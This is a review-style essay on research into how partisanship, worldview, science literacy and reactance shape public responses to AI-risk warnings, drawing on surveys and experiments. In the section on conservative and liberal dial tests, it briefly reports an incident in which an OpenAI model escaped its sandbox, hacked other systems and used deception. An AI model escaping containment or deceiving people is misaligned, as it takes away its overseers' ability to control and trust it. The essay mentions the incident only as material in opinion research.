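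The calculation can't explain everything Taber and Lodge found. If both readers then saw an equally good study with the opposite conclusion, the two studies would cancel out and the readers would return to their original views. Students who moved further apart after reading both sides must have done something else, such as adding their own arguments. Taber and Lodge see some sense in this, because someone who has thought hard about an issue may have good reason to trust that thinking over a political opponent's claim. They allow that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article.

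Druckman and McGrath (2018) raise the same difficulty about climate change, the usual example of a scientific question that became partisan. Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to think human activity is a main cause of warming. One explanation is that Republicans reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath suggest that the parties might instead differ over what counts as credible information, in which case the remedy would be a source Republicans trust.

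Defenders of motivated reasoning have replied with designs that remove these other explanations. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) reports an experiment in which neither Bayes' rule nor a general preference for confirming evidence could distort people's judgments, yet their judgments were still distorted in the direction of their motives. Suppose a woman guesses how much unemployment rose under a president she supports, choosing a figure she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then gets a message that the true figure is lower. She considered that message as likely as its opposite, so her earlier beliefs give her no reason to trust one more than the other. If she still trusts the good news more, it is probably because she wants it to be true.

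So motives do seem to influence people's political beliefs. But how much they affect reactions to AI warnings depends on whether people feel their party has anything at stake.

### Arguments that a leader opposes

The party-line view holds that people move toward their leader's position when they learn what it is, and that they then stop listening to arguments against it. These two claims are easy to confuse. Tappin and Rand, now with Adam Berinsky, tested both in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023).

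More than 5,000 Americans took part in a survey in September 2021, all either Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Each person gave an opinion on five of 24 issues, which included tariffs, foreign aid and the death penalty. Before each answer, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Republicans learned that Trump had endorsed techniques such as waterboarding for suspected terrorists. Some read a paragraph citing a Senate report that these techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

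Learning the leader's position moved people toward it. The arguments moved them the other way, by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. Rand and Tappin report in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) that this held across the issues, demographic groups and types of cue. They conclude that people took both the cue and the argument into account as separate pieces of evidence. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) repeated the analysis without first seeing the original code's results and found that it held up under several further checks. This confirms the calculations but does not test a new group of people.

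The experiment is the best evidence against the idea that party loyalty stops people from responding to arguments. The leaders' positions also moved people, so it doesn't show that leaders are harmless. The cues gave only Trump's or Biden's position, whereas in a real campaign friendly media would also give followers reasons and rebuttals. A Republican who hears that Trump dismisses AI warnings, along with arguments that the warnings are a ploy by technology companies, might respond less to a warning than one who knows only Trump's position.

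Leaders may also matter more when they say something unexpected. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played participants speeches for and against immigrants by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared them with versions read by an actor. The leaders had an influence beyond the words themselves only when they gave members of their own party an unexpected message. For AI, this suggests that a surprising warning from a Republican president could move Republicans more than the same words from a stranger, and that leaders have more influence than usual early on, while voters are still unsure what their party thinks.

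### Party differences over AI

On AI's overall risk, American voters had not split by party when Eom and colleagues surveyed them in October 2025.

| Share of each group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find AI very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| Find AI very or extremely beneficial for society | 27.1% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
| Support federal funding of AI research | 54.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
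| Support industry funding of AI research | 56.7% | 47.1% | 52.7% |

The 1.7-point gap between the parties on risk is well within chance error for a survey of about 2,500 people. The gap of almost 10 points on federal funding is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may reflect views on federal spending more than views on AI, since the parties differ by only 4 points on industry funding. Independents see less benefit in AI than either party and give less support to both kinds of funding, whereas a dispute between the parties should put them somewhere in the middle.

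Eom and colleagues found a similar lack of polarization in their 2022 survey. Other questions show larger gaps. In Roser's figures, for example, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI. These results don't rule out the party-line view, which predicts a split only after leaders take sides. President Trump has taken a highly visible side by calling AI warnings a hoax, but voters would also need to notice this and see the other party's leaders take the opposite side before the view predicts a split.

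Even a growing gap wouldn't prove that partisans reject warnings, since followers could be copying their leaders while still responding to arguments.

### When conservatives were the more wary

An older finding points the opposite way from Roser's. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five surveys of Americans recruited online, in which conservatives were less comfortable with AI than liberals. Castelo and Ward attribute this to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threat and uncertainty. If they are right, conservatives should worry more about AI because of their temperament, whatever their leaders think.

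In the first survey, 400 people read about AI's promise and two risks: that it could take people's jobs, and that it might become more intelligent than humans and hurt them. They then rated their comfort with AI from 0 to 100. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with driverless cars and AI medical diagnosis, but social conservatism accounted for only 4% of the variation in comfort with the first and 1% with the second. Because everyone read about the risks, this survey can't show whether conservatives reacted to them more strongly. In later surveys that left out the risks, social conservatism predicted less comfort with AI for tasks with serious consequences, such as driving a car, but not for trivial ones, such as recommending music.

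Castelo and Ward then tried to make conservatives more favorable to AI through moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. In their fourth study, some people read that AI in healthcare would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity, which conservatives tend to value. Others read that it would give people more equal access to care, an appeal to fairness. Conservatives' average support was 6.76 after the purity argument and 6.51 after the fairness argument, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group of about 50. Liberals' average support was lower after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness argument (7.90).

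The fifth study tested 200 conservatives and added appeals to patriotism and tradition. Support was nearly identical after the conservative and liberal versions, at 6.23 and 6.26. The results show that conservative language did no better than liberal language, but neither study had a group that read no argument, so the arguments may have changed conservatives' support a good deal or not at all.

Castelo and Ward measured willingness to rely on AI for particular jobs rather than concern about its effect on society. Their participants also answered before ChatGPT existed, when for most people AI meant driverless cars and film recommendations. Their finding is therefore a poor guide to how conservatives see AI now, but it is a reason not to assume that Republicans will be the less worried party.

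### Warnings tested on liberals and conservatives

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how both sides reacted to AI warnings. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

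The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to be concerned about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The new script worked with both liberals and conservatives. Engagious reports that risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

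Distrust of technology executives explains the apparent party split in the July result at least as well as party loyalty does, since the account of the Hugging Face incident didn't depend on the three men's honesty. None of the three leads a party, and Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024, so party loyalty alone would not lead conservatives to reject a warning that carried his name.

The tests can't settle the matter, because they were focus groups without random assignment. Different people took part at different times, and Engagious changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. News about the incident was also spreading between the rounds. Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants, so readers can't tell how large the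 differences were. Dial ratings measure how much people liked a passage, not whether it changed their views.

Opinions on regulation depended less on the warnings. In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would not bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals mainly doubted that companies would follow the rules or that government would enforce them well. These differences are about who should act and how, and they could persist even if a warning raised worry equally on both sides.

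### What an experiment on AI and party would have to show

A convincing test would randomly vary both the warning and a party leader's position on AI risk. Suppose researchers measured Republicans' worry on a 7-point scale in four conditions. The invented averages below show what they would find if Republicans considered both the leader's position and the argument, and if the leader's position kept the argument from affecting them.

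| What Republicans see | Both count | Leader blocks the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Warning | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Republican leader dismisses AI risk | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Warning and dismissal | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The leader lowers worry by 0.3 in both columns, and the two accounts differ only in the last row. If both the leader and the argument count, the warning still adds 0.4 for people who know that their leader disagrees, but if the leader blocks the argument, the warning adds nothing. To support the party-line view fully, the experiment would have to produce the second pattern, and again among Democrats when a Democratic leader dismisses the risk. Comparing Republicans with Democrats after a plain warning would be a weaker test, since the groups may differ in age, education or what they have already heard about AI. One such comparison, from an experiment with AI narratives in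 three countries, found no difference in response by ideology.

If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the study would need about 1,800 Republicans to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the warning's effect from 0.4 points to zero.

Even the second pattern would leave open whether Republicans refused to accept the warning or sincerely believed that their leader knew better. A study could test this by asking factual questions about a documented AI incident and paying a random half of the participants for correct answers. Payment should narrow the gap between the parties if people were adjusting their answers to suit their party, but answers should stay much the same if people trusted different sources.

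## The view that scientific knowledge and trust in science divide people further

A common explanation for why people doubt what scientists say about a risk, called the deficit model, is that they know too little science to follow the evidence. It predicts that disagreement shrinks as people learn more. A rival theory, cultural cognition, predicts the opposite on contested subjects. It holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups, and that people who know a lot of science are especially good at defending those beliefs. If so, an AI warning could divide readers who know a lot of science more than those who know little.

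### Worldviews and the risks people accept

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people's ideas about how to organize society influence which dangers they take seriously. Cultural cognition is only one of several competing ways to interpret and test that claim, as its leading proponent, Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, points out in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Kahan and his colleagues measure people's worldviews on two scales:

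- The hierarchy scale runs from hierarchical to egalitarian. One item states that the country must greatly reduce inequalities of wealth, race and sex, and people who disagree score as more hierarchical.
- The individualism scale runs from individualist to communitarian. One item states that government should limit people's choices for the good of society, and people who disagree score as more individualist.

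Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, so they tend to doubt environmental risks that would justify restricting them. Egalitarian communitarians blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they readily believe that these activities are dangerous.

Kahan thinks people keep to their group's view because they have more to lose by leaving it than by being wrong. One person's opinion on climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. An Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about warming might be shunned by coworkers, and so might an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. So it is sensible for each of them to conform, even though everyone suffers if the public can't agree about a real danger. Knowing science and being good with numbers help people conform, because they make it easier to find evidence for the group's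 position and explain away evidence against it.

If hierarchical individualists came to see AI warnings as an attack on business, each account would predict effects like those below. The numbers are invented and refer to a 7-point scale of worry.

| Readers of the warning | Cultural cognition | Deficit model | Parallel persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians, low science literacy | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
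| Hierarchical individualists, low science literacy | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Egalitarian communitarians, high science literacy | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Hierarchical individualists, high science literacy | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Under cultural cognition, people with the two worldviews respond almost equally to the warning at low literacy (a difference of 0.1 points) but very differently at high literacy (0.8 points). Statisticians call this a three-way interaction, because literacy changes how much the warning's effect depends on worldview. Under the deficit model, the difference shrinks from 0.2 points at low literacy to zero at high literacy.

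### Science literacy and climate change

The best-known evidence for cultural cognition comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and worked on 14 arithmetic problems. In one, they had to find the price of a ball, given that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

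People who scored higher on the science quiz and the arithmetic test worried slightly less about climate change (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09), whereas the deficit model predicts that they would worry more. Worldview mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. This gap was larger than the one political orientation alone would predict between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, even though the average member of each worldview group was an independent who only leaned toward a party.

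Kahan and colleagues found that the gap was largest among people with the highest scores. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened with knowledge. These results count against one possible defense of the deficit model, that people rely on their group only when they can't judge the evidence themselves. If that were true, the gap should be smallest among people with the highest scores.

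These correlations are small. Knowledge accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in concern among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4% among hierarchical individualists. A rough calculation compares two people in each group, one scoring one standard deviation above average on knowledge and the other one standard deviation below. The more knowledgeable egalitarian communitarian would rate the risk about half a point higher, and the more knowledgeable hierarchical individualist about 0.8 points lower. The gap between the groups, which averages more than four points, would therefore be about 1.4 points wider between the more knowledgeable pair. The study is strong evidence that knowledge doesn't bring the two sides together, but weaker evidence that it drives them much further apart.

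The study also can't show how anyone responds to a message, because the participants didn't read one. Kahan and colleagues call their explanation provisional and say it needs experimental testing.

### Information about an unfamiliar technology

In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan and four co-authors gave some participants a balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks. Most participants knew little about the subject beforehand. Among those who read nothing, people with different worldviews held similar opinions. Those who read the account divided by worldview, with hierarchical individualists becoming more favorable to the technology and egalitarian communitarians less favorable.

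The nanotechnology experiment suggests that even an unfamiliar subject can divide people. Most people had no firm view of AI in its early years either. But the experiment's participants read about benefits as well as risks, so each group could shift by giving more weight to one half of the text. Most AI warnings describe only harms. If a group became more favorable to AI after such a warning, that would be backfire, which the experiment did not test for. The experiment tested how worldview influences reactions to information, but not whether scientific skill strengthens that influence.

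A later study, *Contested science*, suggests that most people don't become more extreme after seeing evidence on nanotechnology or climate change. Only 8.8% of participants became more extreme in their existing view on nanotechnology, and 11.9% did on climate change. Nearly all of the nanotechnology group had already believed strongly in its benefits, while the climate change group came from across the range of opinion. If AI resembled nanotechnology, the people who became more extreme would mostly be committed enthusiasts, not everyone with a particular worldview.

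### Why only some issues divide the knowledgeable

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that only a small minority of issues, such as climate change, gun control and nuclear power, divide people by worldview, and that there is no reason to expect science comprehension to polarize people on the others. Science comprehension polarizes people only where a position has come to signal membership of a group.

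Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested how far the pattern extends, using the 2006 and 2010 waves of the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. For each of six subjects, they tested whether the gap in beliefs between liberals and conservatives was wider among people with more general education, more science courses or higher scores on a science quiz. They also tested the gap between people with more and less fundamentalist religious beliefs in the same way. The table shows which measures were associated with a significantly wider gap, at the strict threshold they set because they ran so many tests.

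| Subject | Wider political gap | Wider religious gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Education, courses, quiz | Education, quiz |
| The Big Bang | Education, courses | Education, courses |
| Human evolution | Education, courses, quiz | Education, courses |
| Climate change | Courses, quiz | None |
| Nanotechnology | None | None |
| Genetically modified foods | None | None |

Genetically modified foods were controversial, but opinions about them did not follow political or religious lines. Respondents with more fundamentalist beliefs viewed nanotechnology less favorably, but that gap didn't grow with education. Some religious groups had taken positions on nanotechnology but had not publicized them much. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may learn sooner what their community thinks, which would widen a gap only after the community has taken a visible position.

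The findings on nanotechnology are mixed. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* lists it among the subjects on which earlier studies had found knowledgeable people most divided. In Drummond and Fischhoff's data, all three estimates point to a slightly narrower political gap among educated people, though chance could easily explain them. The 2009 experiment is compatible with this result, because conservatives and liberals who have hardly heard of a technology can hold similar views in a survey and still divide once someone explains it to them.

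The climate result is also less certain than it looks in the table, because only 141 people answered all the necessary questions. The survey asked them to suppose that the climate was changing and say how much this would bother them, which was an awkward question for anyone who thought it wasn't. The evidence on evolution and the Big Bang comes from much larger groups of 2,058, but those questions may have measured religious identity as much as belief about the facts, since respondents could not separate what scientists think from what they think themselves.

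### Different motives or different information

Knowledgeable people on opposite sides may have learned different things. Suppose everyone starts with even odds that a technology is dangerous, and each alarming article doubles those odds while each reassuring one halves them. Three in five articles are alarming in one community, and two in five in another. Someone who has read five articles will put the chance of danger at 67% in the first community and 33% in the second. After ten articles, the figures will be 80% and 20%. The gap grows from 33 points to 60, even though everyone treats the articles the same way and nobody is trying to protect their group's position.

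The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* acknowledges elsewhere that people see more information that suits their outlook and that this adds to polarization, so the two explanations can both be true. They predict different results when everyone reads the same new article. In the example of the well-read people, one more alarming article would move the person at 80% to 89% and the person at 20% to 33%. If the second person were using their knowledge to defend the group, they would move less or not at all.

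Earlier reading is a weaker explanation for the 2009 experiment, because people who knew little about nanotechnology still divided over the same text. However, they may have had relevant beliefs about other technologies. Someone who has learned that companies often hide dangers has reason to take the risks in a balanced text more seriously, while someone who has seen many false alarms has reason to discount them. Tappin and colleagues' argument about trust applies here too, because different interpretations of a text don't show whether readers were motivated to reach a particular conclusion.

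Overconfidence could also explain the divide. If education increases people's confidence faster than it improves their judgment, educated people will hold more extreme positions even if they are no better at defending their group's views. Skill at defending a position can't explain why earlier studies, as Drummond and Fischhoff note, found wider gaps even among people who merely thought they knew a lot.

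### Four traits that are easy to confuse

Science literacy, education, knowledge of AI and trust in scientists don't always go together, and each may affect responses to warnings differently. A person can score well on a science quiz without a degree, know a lot about AI but little biology, or have a doctorate and distrust scientists.

Science literacy may help people judge whom to listen to. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated how much they believed a scientific claim that someone disputed. Belief averaged 5.54 when the person disputing it was an expert in the field and 6.19 when the person was not. It averaged 5.67 when the person had no financial or other stake in the matter and 6.06 when they did. Only participants with greater science literacy took the person's expertise and stake into account. Scientifically literate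 people might likewise respond more than others to a warning from an independent AI researcher but less to one from a company that sells AI. Literacy would then change the effect of a warning without dividing people by worldview.

Education covers much more than science, and it is correlated with income, occupation and interest in politics, any of which could affect how people respond. A degree may also help people recognize their party's position, but this would matter little for AI as long as the parties' voters hold similar views of its risks.

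Knowledge of a particular subject seems not to divide people the way general scientific knowledge does. In Drummond and Fischhoff's data, people who knew more about nanotechnology were no more divided over it by politics or religion than people who knew less, and the same was true of climate change and knowledge of the polar regions. Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the arguments about its dangers, since a person may understand how a chatbot works without having heard why anyone fears AI.

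Trust in scientists does not inherently divide people. *Understanding factual belief polarization* predicts that such trust should narrow disagreement over facts, while education and interest in politics should widen it. Drummond and Fischhoff found that people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings on all six subjects. But trust did not change the gaps between liberals and conservatives, and its influence was similar at every level of education.

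Trust can still produce a party difference if one party has more of it. Suppose a scientist's warning raises worry by 0.6 points among people who trust scientists and by 0.1 among people who don't. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans trust scientists (invented figures), the warning will raise Democrats' worry by 0.45 points on average and Republicans' by 0.30. This difference would appear even if no Republican rejected the warning for party reasons. A different messenger could remove it, but more science lessons would have no effect on it.

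### Worldviews, education and attitudes to AI

In an early study, the worldviews that divide Americans over climate change did not divide them in the same way over AI. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and suspicion of technology. A statistical model that included these four values explained 27% of the variation in how much people expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 13% without them.

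Individualists were more favorable to AI than communitarians, as they are to many technologies. Egalitarians were also more favorable than hierarchical people, although they are usually warier of technology. Because hierarchical individualists are high on individualism but low on egalitarianism, the two tendencies would partly cancel out, leaving a smaller gap than on climate change. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have seen automated decisions as a check on unfair hierarchies, though they add that this view would conflict with growing evidence that AI systems can be biased. The link between egalitarianism and support for AI may well have weakened or reversed since 2021 as more people heard about such bias. An earlier survey in Spain had already found egalitarians more opposed to AI.

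O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's program, most of whom worked in computing. The students supported the use of AI much more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a 5-point scale, but supported government regulation almost exactly as much. Their views also varied more between uses of AI than the public's did. For example, they were far more supportive of self-driving cars, but slightly less likely to think that AI recommendation systems benefit society. Knowledge of AI may therefore lead people to distinguish more sharply between its uses, rather than simply making them for or against it. The students were also younger, richer and more often male than the public, which could explain part of the difference.

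In more recent data, education and respect for science are more closely related to hopes for AI than to fears about it. Eom and colleagues divided their 2025 sample by what they call the cultural authority of science, which combines trust in science, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and belief that science and technology benefit society.

| Group | AI very or extremely risky for society | AI very or extremely beneficial for society | Support industry funding of AI research |
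|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 48.3% | 20.8% | 39.3% |
| Some college | 49.2% | 26.2% | 51.3% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1% | 27.8% | 60.7% |
| Low authority of science | 52.9% | 18.0% | 42.0% |
| Moderate authority | 44.4% | 22.1% | 49.6% |
| High authority | 48.4% | 36.6% | 64.5% |

People in the high-authority group were twice as likely as people in the low-authority group to expect large benefits, but nearly as likely to see large risks. Part of the difference in expected benefits is built in, because the authority measure includes optimism about science and technology. The table doesn't support the idea that a lack of education makes people worry about AI, or that it keeps them from worrying. It also can't confirm or refute cultural cognition. That would require comparing the party or worldview gap among graduates with the same gap among people who left school earlier.

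The parties barely differed on AI's risks, but Eom and colleagues found that they differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A warning about AI that relies heavily on scientists' word could therefore divide the parties even though AI risk itself has not. People who trust scientists aren't necessarily more worried about AI, however. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, describe an American survey from early 2020 in which people who trusted scientists supported AI more. Their own analysis used answers from 32,330 people in 20 countries and territories, collected in 2019 and 2020. More educated people and those who trusted institutions more were somewhat more likely to call AI good for society, but the links were weak, and the trust measure combined scientists with government, the military,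 the news media and business leaders. People who trust scientists may therefore start out less worried about AI but respond more when scientists warn them about it.

### A scientist and a journalist on AI's energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, come closest to testing whether trust in the messenger matters for AI risk information. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. Two texts explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two warned that AI might come to use as much electricity as a country such as the Netherlands or Sweden. Each message was attributed to scientific work in one version and to a news article in the other.

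On a scale from −100 to +100, the warning lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The positive message raised it by 20 points when it came from a scientist and by 21 when it came from the news. The warning also lowered expectations of AI's impact on humanity by about 10 points, from either source. The source clearly made a difference to only one outcome, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge after the positive message, and a single difference among all the outcomes could easily be due to chance.

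Before reading anything, participants in the comparison group had rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from the news media at 47. Despite this gap, the scientists' version had no clear advantage, perhaps because the two versions were almost identical and cited the same figures. Some readers may also have assumed, correctly, that the journalists were reporting scientists' findings. The result suggests that a source label makes little difference when the facts are the same, but it doesn't show that trust is irrelevant.

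Brodeur and colleagues planned to test whether people who trusted scientists more responded more strongly, but they left that analysis for later work. The similar averages for the scientists' and journalists' versions don't rule out such a difference, because people who distrust scientists might have responded only to the journalists' version, and people who distrust the media only to the scientists'.

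Reading any of the texts also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. This fits poorly with the idea that information polarizes people by making them overconfident, though reading a single paragraph is very different from years of education.

Neither of these studies tests the three-way pattern of information, worldview and science literacy, because neither included a science quiz. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured worldviews but had no comparison group without information, and Brodeur and colleagues randomized information but did not use the worldview scales. The three-country experiment with AI narratives included worldview measures, so it can at least show whether worldview affects how people respond to a message. With equal groups and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experiment would need about 2,300 people for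 an 80% chance of detecting a three-way interaction of 0.7 points, the size in the invented example. If the interaction were half as large, it would need more than 9,000.

AI's energy use would be a good subject for such an experiment because it connects AI to climate change, where worldviews already divide people. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports a 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI's environmental impact. That was the smallest party gap for any industry in the poll, but much larger than the gap Eom and colleagues found on AI's risk to society. Concern was also higher among college graduates (45%) than among people without a high school degree (25%). If scientific knowledge currently divides people over any AI warning, it is more likely to be one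 about electricity and emissions than one about lost jobs or human extinction.

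## The view that warnings harden people who dismiss the risk

People who have already heard and rejected the case for AI risk may be annoyed to hear it again. According to the hardening view, this annoyance makes them more certain with each new warning that the danger is imaginary. If so, a campaign could make most of the public more worried while making its firmest opponents harder to persuade.

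### Ignoring a warning, rejecting its author, and backfire

A warning backfires when dismissive readers end up less worried than similar people who never saw it. People often use the word for milder results. Readers may have ignored the warning and kept their view, or they may have decided that the author is a crank or a salesman, which doesn't tell us whether their view of AI changed. The invented averages below, all on 7-point scales, show how each result would look in an experiment on dismissive people.

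| Result | Worry without warning | Worry with warning | Trust in author without warning | Trust in author with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rejection of the messenger | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Backfire | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The last two rows have the same loss of trust, but worry rises in one and falls in the other. Angry replies on social media could come from either kind of reader.

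Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, express the difference between resistance and backfire in an equation. They studied corrections of false political beliefs and let the effect of a correction depend on the reader's ideology. For AI warnings, with *D* as a measure of how dismissive a person was beforehand, the equivalent is

effect of warning on worry = β₁ + β₃ × *D*

Suppose *D* runs from 0 to 7, β₁ is 0.6 and β₃ is −0.1. The warning then adds 0.6 points of worry at *D* = 0, adds nothing at *D* = 6, and takes away 0.1 at *D* = 7. People at 6 resist the warning, and it backfires only among people at 7. Even that backfire could come from assuming a straight line, because if the real effect shrinks to zero and stays there, the best-fitting line can still dip below zero at the end. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on the most dismissive people directly.

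### How reactance works

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory, describing reactance as a motive to recover a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the process in four steps. Suppose a designer uses AI every day and thinks the fears about it are silly.

1. She has a freedom. She knows that she may use AI and think what she likes about it, and she feels able to do both.
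2. A message threatens that freedom. It tells her that she must stop using AI and must support a ban.
3. The threat arouses reactance. She gets angry and starts thinking of objections.
4. She tries to restore her freedom. She might use AI more than before or defend it more firmly, which is the boomerang effect. She might instead encourage other people to use it, or disparage the author.

Only the boomerang effect is backfire. If she relieves her anger by insulting the author, her view of AI may not change at all.

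Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it when people moved away from the position a message urged. In 2005, Dillard and Shen measured it in two studies, one using messages that urged people to floss and the other using messages that urged students to drink less. They combined people's reports of anger with their negative thoughts about the message. This score fully accounted for the link between feeling one's freedom threatened and having a less favorable attitude and weaker intentions. That fits Brehm's account, in which a threat to freedom causes reactance, which then causes resistance. But anger and objections aren't unique to reactance, and in later experiments insults and poor arguments produced the same mixture. If an AI warning makes dismissive readers angry, they may think it is badly argued rather than feel that it threatens their freedom.

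The theory gives a reason to expect warnings to harden dismissive people in particular. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. People who had felt uncertain reacted no differently to controlling and supportive messages. Someone who has considered the case for AI risk and rejected it probably feels more certain than someone who has never thought about it.

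Wording should matter too. Researchers usually compare forceful messages, which use words such as "must" and "ought", to milder ones, which use "perhaps" or "maybe". In a 1991 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, forceful messages against drinking increased students' drinking more than mild ones did. A plain statement that AI could cause a disaster contains no order, so it should arouse less reactance than a demand that people give up AI or support a ban. It could still arouse some, because people also react against messages they see as attempts to persuade them.

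### The evidence for backfire

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Nyhan and Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest. Students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a passage correcting it. One article quoted President Bush implying that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. The correction cited the Duelfer Report, the official report that found no stockpiles or active weapons program.

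A Washington Post article that Nyhan quoted in *Corrections research in Washington Post* reported that 34% of conservatives who read only the claim thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion, while 64% of those who also read the correction thought Iraq had really had them. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that people can argue against unwelcome information so vigorously that they end up with more support for their view in mind than they started with.

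Some of the apparent backfire could also have come from people who accepted the report's main finding. The study's definition of a false belief included the belief that Iraq had moved or hidden its weapons, which other researchers had treated as an interpretation of the fact that nobody found any. A conservative who has just read that inspectors found nothing may want to know why, and hidden weapons would explain it.

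In other studies, some people's views on policies and candidates shifted against the information they were given. Nyhan and Reifler cite an experiment in which some Republicans read that neighborhood conditions contribute to the prevalence of type 2 diabetes. They became less likely than other Republicans to support public health measures aimed at such conditions. In a mock election, some participants liked their preferred candidate more after reading negative information about them.

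*Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012) argues that motivated reasoning and group identity can make messages about the risks of climate change increase polarization over policies to limit it. According to a Big Think article by Erik Nisbet's brother, one practical conclusion is that campaigns about risks to residents of people's own city or state are less likely to divide them by party. In another climate experiment, publicized in 2016, Republicans who read messages in favor of government action became more opposed to it and less willing to act themselves. These effects were two or three times as large among the third or so of respondents most interested in politics.

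The climate studies look more relevant to AI than the Iraq experiment does, because they used messages about a future danger. But they mainly measured support for action, and a person can oppose a carbon tax more strongly after a warning without thinking the climate any safer. Similarly, a warning about AI might make a libertarian more hostile to regulation and slightly more worried about AI. Researchers who measured only support for regulation would record a backfire, even though the warning had increased worry.

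### Attempts to find it again

The Iraq result did not hold up when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006. This time the correction moved conservatives toward the accurate belief, as *Processing political misinformation* recounts. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime. This is possible, but they proposed the explanation after the repeat failed, so it needs its own test.

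Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for backfire on 52 issues, chosen from the polarized subjects where it seemed most likely. No correction produced it in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. An earlier draft, based on 8,100 people and 36 issues, had found one case, again on Iraq's weapons, according to Poynter (2016). Even that result depended on the wording of the correction.

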